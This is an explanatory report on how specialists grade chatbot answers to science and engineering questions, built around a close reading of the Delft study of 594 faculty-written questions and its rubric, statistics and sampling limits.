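# Expert ratings of chatbot answers to questions in natural science and engineering

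## What it means to have experts rate a chatbot's answers

To test a chatbot by expert rating, researchers ask it questions written by people who work in a field, and specialists grade the answers. The practice spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of the earliest studies gave ChatGPT existing exams in subjects such as medicine and law, while others asked specialists for new questions. An unusually broad study of the second kind, *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering* (Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues, 2024), had faculty members at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands grade answers to their own questions. Whether scores from such studies should be read like exam marks depends on details that are rarely quoted with the average.

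### The system under test

A large language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and this training sets billions of internal numbers called parameters. A chatbot is a product built around one or more such models. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

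The model receives more text than the prompt the user types. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) explains that every conversation opens with fixed instructions that guide the model's behaviour, and that some systems also fetch web pages and attach them to the question. A rater therefore grades one product in one configuration, and a result for ChatGPT in one month may not hold in the next.

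The same prompt can also produce different answers on the same afternoon. The model builds an answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step the software draws the next token by lot, with likelier tokens standing a better chance. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual rule. If the model assigns token i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of drawing that token is

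P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and T, the temperature, is an adjustable setting. Suppose that at T = 1 a model halfway through a formula gives the digit 3 a probability of 70% and the digit 8 a probability of 30%. Lowering T to 0.5 shifts the odds to about 84% and 16%, and as T approaches zero the 3 wins every time. At T = 1, about three users in ten would get the 8, from the very same model.

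A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the load on the server. Computers round off as they add, so the order in which they sum numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small change can alter which one the model picks. A study that collects one answer per question therefore grades only one of the answers the chatbot could have given. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues did this and acknowledge that other answers might have been better or worse.

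### From a question to a score

The procedure varies little between studies. Researchers collect questions and submit each one to the chatbot, preferably in a fresh conversation so that earlier exchanges do not affect the answer. Experts then score the answers using a rubric, a written grading scheme that lists what to judge and what each score means. The researchers average the scores.

Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, applied this procedure to a difficult area of physics, the copper-oxide ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. A panel of twelve specialists wrote 67 questions, and six AI systems answered them in December 2024. Nine of the experts each graded the text of the answers to a share of the questions, without knowing which system had produced which answer. They scored each answer 2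 (good), 1 (ok) or 0 (bad) on each of four criteria, which were balance of perspectives, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and supporting evidence.

An invented example shows how an expert scores an answer. A horizontal steel beam 2 metres long is rigidly fixed to a wall at one end. A load F of 1,200 newtons hangs from the free end. The beam's bending stiffness EI, which combines the stiffness of the steel with the shape of the cross-section, is 400,000 newton square metres. Ignoring the beam's own weight, how far does the free end sink?

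Suppose the chatbot correctly identifies the beam as a cantilever and notes that the standard formula assumes a straight, uniform beam and small deflections. It then gives the deflection as FL³/(8EI), where L is the length, substitutes the numbers correctly, gets 3 millimetres, and recommends a deeper section if that is too much. The only mistake is the 8, which applies when the load is spread evenly along the beam. For a load at the tip, the factor is 3, and the end sinks 8 millimetres. If the design rules allow a deflection of 1/400 of the length, or 5 millimetres, an engineer who trusts the answer will approve a beam that breaks the rules.

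A rubric divides the judgement of such an answer into criteria, each covering one aspect of quality. For each score on a criterion there is an anchor, the sentence that says what the score means. The Delft rubric has anchors for scores from 1 to 5, and a rater could apply some of them to the beam answer like this:

| Criterion | Possible score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level of English | 5 | Fluent, with the right technical terms |
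| Question relatedness | 5 | Every paragraph concerns this beam |
| Completeness of answer | 5 | Assumptions, formula, working and result are all there |
| Scientific correctness | 4 or 2 | One digit is wrong, and the result depends on it |
| Impact of answer implementation | 2 | A designer could approve a beam that sags too far |

The problem is in the fourth row, where the wording of the anchors does not settle the score. A 4 means the scientific content is "mostly correct", and a 2 means it is "mostly incorrect". A hurried rater who does not check the formula will give a 5. A rater who counts statements will find nearly all of them true and give a 4, but one who cares about the number the engineer asked for will see that it is less than half the true value and consider even a 2 too high.

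Specialists in assessment call a rubric analytic if graders score components or criteria separately, and holistic if they make one overall judgement. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments* describes two medical schools, one using each kind. Graders at the first award a point for every required component of an answer, while graders at the second place the whole answer in one of three bands, the highest of which is "meets expectations". Schulze Balhorn and colleagues call their rubric analytical but also describe their assessment as holistic, by which they mean that it covers many aspects of an answer. In the rest of this report, "holistic" means one overall judgement.

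### Questions with a key and questions without one

The beam question is closed-ended, meaning it has one definite, checkable answer. The 8 millimetres is the reference answer, which a grader uses to mark responses. A program can do the marking without an engineer, by comparing 3 with 8 and failing the response regardless of how fluent its prose is.

An automatic benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose answers a program or a model scores, without a person judging each one. In GSM8K, a well-known example, the questions are grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a response passes if its final answer exactly matches the stored one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Human ratings played some part in 13.0%, and only 1.8% relied on them alone.

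An open-ended question has no single checkable answer. Guo and colleagues' superconductivity questions include some that are open-ended and some that are not. One asks how much doping (a change in the number of charge carriers) a particular material needs before its electronic structure changes form. The answer is a number, and all six systems gave a satisfactory one. Another asks for the evidence behind a disputed theory of these materials. The panel listed ten findings that a full answer should include, and even the best responses covered only a few of them. Such a list works rather like an answer key, but specialists had to write it, and someone still has to decide whether a response makes one of the ten points or only uses similar words. Some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first, for that decision.

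### Why the raters are experts

Researchers who wanted human judgements of long answers used to hire crowdworkers, people recruited online without any particular training in the subject. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) argued that crowdworkers cannot reliably tell whether a specialist answer is correct, and hired domain experts instead. These experts had training and work experience in the field of the questions they judged, and together they covered seven fields, from biology to law. For each question, they read two answers, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice.

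The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and crowdworkers did in 20. Completeness was decisive 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can see without knowing the subject. The two groups had judged different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction, because a reader has to know what an answer should include to notice that something is missing.

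Good prose makes an answer even harder for lay readers to judge. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised errors less well as answers became more plausible and fluent. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a chatbot's answer without explanation or sources agreed with it 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% of the time when it was wrong. They also spent less time on the wrong answers. The experimenters caution that this reversal probably arose because they deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. That caveat offers little reassurance about technical questions, since most lay readers cannot answer those either. In the beam example the prose is excellent, and a reader who doesn't know the formula for a cantilever has nothing else to judge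 the answer by.

Expert ratings take time to collect. The experts whom Xu and colleagues hired reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Guo and colleagues argue that questions as advanced as theirs need world experts as graders, and they say the difficulty of getting these experts' time is a major limitation of the method. Newer models appeared before they published, so their results were already out of date.

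### What a score can be trusted for

Reliability is how consistent a score is when the rating is repeated. The same expert might score the same answer again later, a different expert might score it, or the chatbot might produce a new answer to the same prompt for an expert to score. Ratings can be consistent across one of these changes but not another, and inter-rater agreement statistics measure only consistency between raters.

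Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam may be perfectly repeatable and still be a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers. Researchers often don't check validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, for example by treating a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically.

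It is easy to make the same mistake with expert ratings. The Delft rubric has a criterion called "reasoning", but the rater sees only finished text. A derivation that the model reproduced from a textbook can look identical to one that it worked out afresh. The score measures how well reasoned the text appeared to that rater, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how well the model reasoned.

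Ratings can be reliable without being valid. If two engineers both overlook the 8 in the beam formula and give the answer a 5 for scientific correctness, they agree perfectly, but both scores are wrong. Experts can also disagree after reading an answer accurately, as when both engineers notice the 8 but one gives a 4 and the other a 2.

Perceived correctness is how correct a rater believes an answer to be, while verified correctness is whether the answer is right, as settled by derivation, experiment, proof or an agreed reference. The answer for the beam can be verified in a few lines. At a distance x from the wall, the sag w obeys EI·w″ = F(L − x), where w″ is the curvature of the bent beam. Integrating twice, with both sag and slope equal to zero at the wall, gives FL³/(3EI) at the tip. One could also hang the load on a real beam and measure the sag. For an open research question, neither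 derivation nor measurement may be possible yet, in which case a rating study can collect only perceived correctness.

An answer's perceived correctness is easy to confuse with its actual correctness, even for people who have distinguished the two. In their abstract, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues write that participants on average perceived ChatGPT's answers as "mostly correct". Their conclusion no longer mentions perception and describes the answers themselves as "between partly and mostly correct".

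## The Delft study of 594 questions

Schulze Balhorn and colleagues collected their participants' ratings between December 2022 and April 2023 and published them in *Scientific Reports* in February 2024. The answers came from ChatGPT in its first months after launch, when it ran on GPT-3.5 and was far weaker than current systems. The study is still worth reading closely because it covered many technical fields with one procedure, and the researchers published enough figures for readers to work out what data the averages are based on.

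### Three questions from each participant

The researchers emailed 900 members of five Delft faculties, and 198 took part. Each participant supplied three questions: one that a Bachelor student should find easy, one at Master level (perhaps from a course the participant taught), and one open research question. The researchers called the open questions "Ph.D. level" because doctoral students usually have to work on one to earn the degree. These questions differ from the other two types in kind as well as in difficulty.

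Most participants were senior academics. There were 47 full professors, 59 associate professors and 71 assistant professors. The other 21 were mainly lecturers, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Fifty-nine participants came from civil engineering and geosciences, 41 from applied sciences, and 37 from mechanical, materials and maritime engineering. Another 36 came from electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science, and 25 from aerospace engineering.

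A script submitted each question to ChatGPT in a new chat session and saved the first answer. The researchers did not rephrase questions that ChatGPT misread. An automated email then sent the three answers and a grading form to the person who had written the questions. Each answer therefore had a single rater, who had chosen the question and knew that ChatGPT had answered it.

The form listed nine criteria in three groups:

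- **Basic skills:** the format of the answer and its level of English.
- **Scientific skills:** how closely the answer related to the question, its completeness, its scientific correctness and its reasoning.
- **Skills beyond scientific knowledge:** critical attitude (whether the answer questions its own reliability), the likely impact of acting on the answer, and the answer's awareness of that impact.

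Participants gave each criterion a score from 1 to 5 or marked it "not applicable".

One participant asked for the best way to synthesise MDMA (ecstasy). ChatGPT declined, saying it was "not appropriate" to explain how to make illegal drugs. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues cite the reply as evidence that OpenAI had built in some safeguards. Raters could not judge ChatGPT's chemistry from this refusal, but the study's rigid rules allowed no other answer to the question.

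### How good the answers seemed

Participants liked the language. The level of English averaged 4.17 across all questions. The highest average in the whole study, 4.46, was for how closely the answers to Bachelor questions related to what the participant had asked. Scores for content were lower:

| | Bachelor | Master | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, average | 3.51 | 2.93 | 2.85 |
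| Scientific correctness, average | 3.76 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| Most common rating for correctness | Mostly correct (69) | Partly correct (66) | Mostly correct (82) |
| Answers rated "completely incorrect" | 10 | 15 | 12 |

Correctness averaged 3.51 across all three levels. Answers to Bachelor questions had the highest average on seven of the nine criteria, and the researchers write in their abstract that ratings fall significantly as the educational level rises. Average correctness, however, drops by 0.41 from Bachelor to Master questions and then rises by 0.08 for open research questions. "Mostly correct" was also a more common verdict for open research questions than for Bachelor or Master questions.

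The most likely reason is that raters had less to check. A Master course question usually has a reference answer, and a lecturer who has marked it many times will spot a wrong factor or an unsuitable method. An open research question has no reference answer, and a response that recites accepted findings can be mostly correct without answering the question. Eleven participants commented that ChatGPT had listed established facts from the literature without interpreting them or ranking the options for future research. One called the answer "basically a mixture of approaches that have been published".

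The top scores fit this explanation too. The paper's text does not include the number of answers rated "completely correct" (a score of 5), but the averages and counts in its table set limits. If all 198 participants scored correctness at every level, the Bachelor answers must have received at least 50 scores of 5, and the answers to open research questions at most about 44. Raters were apparently willing to call an answer to an open question mostly correct but more reluctant to call it completely correct, which is sensible when nobody knows the complete answer.

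Participants rated 37 of the 594 answers (about 6%) "completely incorrect". Schulze Balhorn and colleagues report that ChatGPT never replied that it did not know. They suggest that this may indicate a lack of critical reflection, and note that OpenAI had warned of plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. OpenAI's product decisions may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022), the December 2022 update made ChatGPT "less likely" to refuse questions. The researchers began collecting answers with the version of 15 December.

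Critical attitude received the lowest average of the nine criteria, 2.11. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is hard to interpret because most of the questions did not ask for critical reflection. Suppose a participant asks for the boiling point of a solvent and ChatGPT gives the right number without further comment. One rater might mark critical attitude "not applicable", which keeps the rating out of the average, while another might give the answer a 1 because it contains no critical reflection.

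### How the analysis of variance works

The researchers used a repeated-measures analysis of variance to test which differences were larger than chance would readily produce. This method compares the variation between group averages, such as those of the three educational levels, with the variation that the groups do not explain, which serves as an estimate of noise. The ratio of the first to the second is called F. If the groups do not really differ, F should be near 1, and a much larger value suggests that at least one group differs from the others.

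"Repeated measures" means that the same person supplied several of the scores, as every Delft participant did by grading three answers. Some people are strict and others generous, and the method removes this difference before it estimates the noise. An invented example with three raters shows how much that can matter:

| Rater | Bachelor | Master | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 2 |
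| Moderate | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Generous | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Statisticians measure variation by adding up squared distances from the overall average, here 3.33. The total for the nine scores is 8, and differences between the levels account for 2 of this. Dividing this 2 by its degrees of freedom (the number of values that can still vary once the averages are known), which is also 2, gives 1.

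An ordinary analysis would treat the other 6 as noise. Divided by its 6 degrees of freedom, the noise is also 1, so F = 1 and the levels do not appear to differ. But 4.67 of those 6 arises only because the strict rater scores low throughout and the generous rater scores high. A repeated-measures analysis removes this part, leaving 1.33 with 4 degrees of freedom, or 0.33 per degree of freedom, and F rises to 3. The advantage of the Bachelor questions is now easier to see, because each rater's scores are compared only with that rater's other scores.

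A p-value usually accompanies F. It is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not differ and every other assumption of the method held. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues instead explain a p-value below 0.05 as a probability of less than 5% that the result occurred by chance. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016), Greenland, Senn and colleagues list this among the common misinterpretations and call it "completely backwards". The p-value is calculated on the assumption that chance alone was at work, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true.

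### What the analysis found

The researchers combined the criteria in each group into a single score. They left out the basic skills because scores for format and English were too weakly correlated to combine. They then tested whether the combined scores depended on skill category (scientific skills or skills beyond scientific knowledge), educational level and faculty, and whether the effect of educational level differed between the two skill categories (an interaction).

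| What the researchers tested | F (degrees of freedom) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Skill category | 92.6 (1, 101) | below 0.001 |
| Educational level | 5.29 (2, 202) | below 0.01 |
| Interaction of category and level | 6.49 (2, 202) | below 0.01 |
| Faculty | 0.79 (4, 101) | 0.53 |

Skill category had by far the largest effect. A reader can estimate the size of an effect from F and its two degrees of freedom, d₁ for the factor and d₂ for the noise:

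share of variation = F·d₁ / (F·d₁ + d₂)

This measure, called partial eta squared, divides the variation due to a factor by the sum of that variation and the relevant noise. It is 92.6/193.6, or about 48%, for skill category and 10.58/212.58, or about 5%, for educational level. Both of the study's main trends are statistically significant, but the one across skill categories is much larger. That trend also depends on scores for critical attitude and similar skills, which many of the questions did not call for.

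A significant result for level does not establish a steady decline either. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, explains that such a test shows only that at least one group differs from the others. A post-hoc test is needed to find out which one differs and in what direction, and Schulze Balhorn and colleagues report no such test between pairs of levels. The interaction between category and level helps a little, because they explain that scientific skills on Bachelor questions scored even higher than the separate effects of the two would predict. Together with the averages, this supports the claim that ChatGPT seemed better on easy Bachelor questions than on the other two kinds. It gives little reason to think that participants saw a difference between its answers to Master and open research questions.

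The result for faculty is even easier to overinterpret. The researchers found no significant difference between the five faculties and concluded that ChatGPT "performs consistently across faculties". They also suggested that earlier results from tests in single subjects could be expected to hold in other domains. Greenland and colleagues warn against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference, because a large p-value often means only that the data are compatible with several possibilities, including an important difference.

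The study could have missed differences between faculties. As the next calculation shows, about 106 participants entered the analysis, or 21 per faculty on average. If participants' average scores typically lie about 0.8 points from their faculty's average, the difference between two faculties of 21 people would have a margin of error of about half a point in either direction. That is more than the gap in correctness between Bachelor and Master questions. Each faculty also contains several fields, and ChatGPT could do well in one and badly in another without changing the faculty's average much.

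### Why only 106 participants counted

The paper does not give the number of participants in the analysis of variance, but it can be calculated from the degrees of freedom. The comparison of faculties uses one overall average per participant and estimates five faculty averages, which leaves N − 5 degrees of freedom for the noise, where N is the number of participants. The reported figure is 101, so N is 106. The test of educational level confirms this, because with three levels its noise should have (N − 5) × 2 degrees of freedom, which matches the figure of 202. The tests therefore leave out 92 of the 198 people who took part.

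The "not applicable" option is the probable cause. The reported rates of use were 2.3% for the basic skills, 8.1% for the scientific skills and 50% for the skills beyond scientific knowledge. (The paper describes these as percentages of participants, but 2.3% of 198 people would be about four and a half people, so they are presumably percentages of individual judgements.) A criterion marked "not applicable" has no score, and missing scores are a problem for this kind of analysis. Muhammad (2023), in *Guidelines for repeated measures statistical analysis approaches with basic science research considerations*, explains that a repeated-measures analysis of variance excludes anyone with a missing measurement.

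A few missing values can therefore remove many people from the analysis. Muhammad simulated the weights of 30 mice at three ages and then deleted 10 of the 90 measurements. The repeated-measures analysis could use only 21 of the mice. In the Delft study, a participant needed a score in both skill categories for all three questions to be included. Even if the researchers averaged whatever scores were available, the analysis would have dropped anyone who marked all three criteria in the last group "not applicable" for one question, along with their usable scores for scientific correctness.

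The participants who dropped out of the tests were probably not a random selection. Someone who asked three factual questions had more reason to consider critical attitude and impact irrelevant than someone who asked about flood defences or vehicle safety. The results therefore describe participants whose questions invited judgements about consequences, and may not hold for the other 92. Muhammad recommends mixed-effects models when measurements are missing. In the mouse example, such a model used all 80 remaining measurements from all 30 mice. The Delft researchers could also have kept far more participants by testing the scientific skills separately.

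### What participants wrote about the answers

Participants wrote 355 optional comments on individual answers. The most frequent complaint, in 91 comments, was that an answer lacked detail or was superficial. This matches the scores, which were much lower for completeness than for level of English. One participant called an answer "mostly narrative and generic" and added that it made sense but lacked depth. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues suggest that a better prompt, such as one that tells ChatGPT to answer like a scientist, might have helped, but they did not test this.

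Another 52 comments were about correctness, and of these, 28 called an answer incorrect and 24 called one correct. In 25 comments, participants compared ChatGPT with students. Some thought it wrote better than most students. Others were surprised by a mistake they would not expect from a student who knew so much, or thought the answer read like a student's guess. One participant who had asked about two methods for controlling machines and processes said that a student who did not fully understand when to replace one with the other "might give this answer".

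These comments contain information that the scores leave out. One participant wrote that an answer would spread a "wrong and harmful perception" of why quantum computers can be faster than ordinary ones, and believed that ChatGPT had picked up a misleading statement that often appears online. A low score for correctness would not have identified the mistake or offered a possible cause for other specialists to check.

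Three of the researchers sorted the comments by subject and by tone. They judged 287 to be neutral, 34 positive and 34 negative, and they took this as a sign that participants had not reacted strongly to the new technology. They call their sorting "fully inter-coder-reliable", but they discussed each case together until they agreed, so it is unknown whether they would have sorted the comments the same way separately.

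### The impact of acting on an answer

The form also asked participants what kind of impact an answer might have if someone acted on it. They named at least one kind for 128 of the 594 answers. The same three researchers grouped the replies into eight types, and some answers fell under more than one type.

| Type of impact | Mentions | What one participant had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 40 | Managing coasts as the sea level rises |
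| Economic | 35 | Losses from faulty design equations |
| Social or political | 30 | Reinforcing harmful theories about developing countries |
| Scientific | 24 | Replacing a researcher |
| Technical | 19 | Stopping a gully from eroding further |
| Safety | 18 | Poor design choices in self-driving vehicles |
| Educational | 8 | Full marks in an exam |
| Health | 5 | An answer that left out the danger of radiation |

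Answers with a safety impact had the lowest average impact score, 2.39, and those with an environmental impact had the highest, 3.33. A score of 2 means that using the answer could lead to harmful consequences, and 3 means that it would be harmless. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT has its most positive impact on the environment and its most negative on safety.

The figures support a weaker conclusion, partly because participants understood the question in different ways. The comment about faulty equations describes what a wrong answer could do, while the one about coasts only names the field in which someone might use the answer. The score also depends on the stakes of the question put to ChatGPT. The same small error might get a 3 in an answer about the history of a method and a 1 in an answer about car brakes, even though ChatGPT did equally well on both.

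The safety average is also based on only 18 mentions. If the scores typically differ from their average by about a point, the margin of error is roughly half a point, and even the top of that range would be just below 3. The result therefore suggests that, where safety was at stake, participants tended to expect harm from the answers they had received. The researchers also warn that a bridge could collapse because an engineer relied on incorrect load calculations.

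### The limitations the researchers state

Schulze Balhorn and colleagues acknowledge that an answer depends on the prompt's wording and on chance. Their study had no comparison group, such as students answering the same questions. Everyone who chose or graded the questions worked at a university, although the researchers expect many of the questions to matter in industry too.

According to the paper, OpenAI changed ChatGPT during the study. The answers came from versions dated between 15 December 2022 and 9 February 2023, and OpenAI released updates on 9 and 30 January. In the release notes, quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023), OpenAI credited both updates with "improved factuality" and the second also with better mathematics. Participants who sent in their questions early may therefore have graded a weaker system than those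 who sent them in late. The paper gives no scores by version, so readers cannot tell whether the updates affected the experts' ratings.

In March 2023, while participants were still returning their grades, OpenAI released GPT-4, which the study does not cover. The Delft researchers have published their survey data and analysis as an Excel workbook, *Supplementary information to "What does ChatGPT know about natural science and engineering?"* (2023). Others can use it to recalculate the averages or try a different statistical model, but they can no longer put the questions to the ChatGPT of early 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn much later models too. Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash* reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

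## Who writes the questions and who counts as an expert

The Delft averages come from 198 academics who chose the questions and graded the chatbot's answers. Other questions or graders could have produced different averages for the same chatbot. Before collecting scores, researchers have to decide where the questions will come from and who counts as an expert.

### Where the questions come from

Specialists can write new questions for the study, as most Delft participants presumably did. The model is then unlikely to have seen them. If a question and its answer were in the training text, the model may repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics* recommends new questions as the best protection against this, and the researchers wrote a new multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 still did better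 on it than professional medical physicists did on average.

However, a newly written question can have an answer that is already published. The numbers in the beam example are invented, but the formula is in every textbook on the subject. Questions that specialists make up at a researcher's request also may not reflect what anyone needs to know. For example, Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025) wrote ten questions about extracting useful compounds from agricultural waste for *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*. The first asks what agricultural byproducts are and why they matter. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a chatbot can help with research.

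Questions from existing courses represent a more definite set of tasks. For *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. GPT-4 answered about 65.8% of them correctly when the researchers combined its responses to eight styles of prompt. This figure is an estimate of how much of EPFL's written coursework a student could answer correctly with a chatbot.

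It covers only part of that coursework, though. The researchers excluded about 57% of the material they first collected because it lacked a question or a solution, duplicated another item, or depended on a diagram or other image. Borges and colleagues say that leaving out images probably made the models look better than they would on the full material. Engineering problems often come with a drawing, and a student might see the beam question as a sketch with the load and dimensions marked.

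The choice of questions can reverse a trend. Delft participants gave the highest scores to answers at Bachelor level, whereas the models in the EPFL study did worse on Bachelor's courses than on Master's courses. Borges and colleagues link the EPFL result to content, since their Bachelor's questions included more mathematical derivations, which the models handled badly, and their Master's questions included more text and code. The Bachelor-level questions in the two studies are therefore not equivalent.

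Lecturers can also distort a sample by picking favourite questions. For *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi told lecturers to choose a course they had taught and draw ten text-based questions from it at random. The lecturers still chose the course, but picking the ten questions a chatbot was most likely to get wrong would have broken the instructions.

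Invented questions and exam questions don't show whether a chatbot helps people at work. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes two traditions in testing question-answering systems. In the Manchester tradition, experts probe what a system can do. In the Cranfield tradition, the test is whether an answer meets the needs of the person who asked. The two are hard to combine because experts usually probe a system with questions they can already answer, which are easier to grade, while people at work ask questions because they don't know the answers. Collections such as ExpertQA, which has questions from specialists in 32 fields, are meant to reflect real needs more closely.

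Finally, researchers can look for questions that models get wrong. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models had scored above 90% on popular benchmarks, which left little room to measure progress. The paper therefore introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set. One way to make a set harder is to try every candidate question on current models and keep only the ones they get wrong, but the resulting scores must be interpreted with care.

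Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 500, so it should score 50% overall. A researcher runs each question once and keeps only the ones the model gets wrong, which will be about 50 from the first group and 450 from the second. The model's score on this new set is therefore 0%. If the researcher runs the same model on the set again, it should get about 45 right from each group, or 18% in total. The model has not improved, and neither score shows how it would do on the original 1,000 questions. Such a set is useful for tracking later models, but an engineer cannot use it to estimate how often to expect a wrong answer.

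### Who accepts the invitation

Schulze Balhorn and colleagues invited 900 people, and 22% of them took part. A low response rate does not by itself bias an average. The bias depends also on how much participants differ from those who stayed away:

bias = (1 − r) × (average of participants − average of non-participants)

where r is the share who took part. Participants gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 3.51 for scientific correctness. If the other 702 people had asked their own questions and given an average of 3.21, the average for all 900 would have been 3.28, and the published figure would be 0.23 too high. If they had given 3.51 as well, there would be no bias at all.

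Even the direction of the difference is hard to guess. Enthusiasts may have replied because they enjoyed ChatGPT, and sceptics because they wanted to expose its faults. The paper gives the faculties and positions of the participants but not those of the people invited, so readers cannot check whether, say, professors or civil engineers were more likely to reply.

Participants also selected the questions. ChatGPT was open to the public throughout, so a participant could have tried several questions on it and submitted the one it answered worst. The three requests that the paper reproduces from the invitation include no rule against this. A sceptic may submit a question chosen to make ChatGPT fail and also grade strictly, while an enthusiast may submit an easy question and grade leniently. The choice of question and the grading would then shift the score in the same direction, and the two effects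 cannot be separated in the data.

The EPFL study has a similar weakness despite its much larger set of questions. Teaching staff volunteered their material, and lecturers worried about cheating may have been keener to contribute. Collecting more questions from the same volunteers would make the average more precise but would not correct any such bias.

### Grading your own question

A major advantage of having question writers grade the answers is that they know what they meant to ask. Suppose a lecturer asks at what load a slender column fails, meaning the load at which it bows sideways, and the chatbot calculates the much higher load that would crush the material. Another grader might accept this as a reasonable reading of the question, but the lecturer will see at once that the chatbot answered the wrong question.

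Authors can also notice what an answer leaves out. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists questioned a system about their own papers. One question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer described a test in which only 8 of 185 microphones needed replacing. The expert called this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main initial test, which had provided most of the lessons about improving the array. A model developer who read the same answer noticed that detail was missing but not that the tests were in the wrong order.

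The drawback is that authors grade against the answer they expected. The lecturer with the column may mark down a sound numerical method for not using the formula they wanted. An author may also be too generous and mentally fill in a missing step because it is familiar. If the question was vague, the author may blame the chatbot for misunderstanding it. The Delft rules made this more likely because nobody could rephrase a question after seeing the answer.

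Even authors who know the material can miss mistakes. After working with scientists on 68 answers, Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up a list of 20 error patterns and tried it with ten other scientists, who judged answers about their own papers. These scientists readily found problems with correctness and completeness, but the list appeared to help them see errors they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations.

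Some studies keep part of the advantage of having question writers grade the answers, with fewer of the drawbacks. At EPFL, 28 members of the teaching staff graded 3,732 answers to open questions from their courses, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. They had marked students' answers to the same questions, so they had already seen other ways to solve them. Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues went further and kept the question writers out of the grading, with sixteen other specialists scoring every system's answers to the ten questions. This loses the writers' knowledge of what each question meant, but that matters little for questions as plain as these.

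An easier safeguard is for question writers to list what a good answer must contain before they see the chatbot's response. They may still overvalue their own approach, but they can't adjust the standard to fit the response, and other specialists can check whether the standard was reasonable.

### How close to the subject an expert must be

"Expert" can mean several things. A researcher in structural mechanics will probably recognise the wrong factor in the beam formula immediately. A physicist could derive the right one but may not know how far design rules allow a beam to sag. A practising engineer is likely to know the limit and notice that the recommended design exceeds it, while a lay reader can judge little except the prose.

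Even specialists in the right science do not always know the answer. For *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) built multiple-choice questions that show a molecule or reaction and ask which feature of its structure best explains an observed effect. Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answered 600 of these before seeing the source papers. At least five of the eight chose the answer that the source paper supports on 94.0% of the questions. At least half of the panel missed it on the remaining 36. The strongest model tested scored 78.6% on the full set of 1,180 questions.

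A majority vote can correct individual chemists' mistakes on multiple-choice questions, because there are only four options and the mistakes partly cancel out. It helps less with a free-form answer if the whole panel lacks the same specialist knowledge.

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a 2023 benchmark, and tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect.

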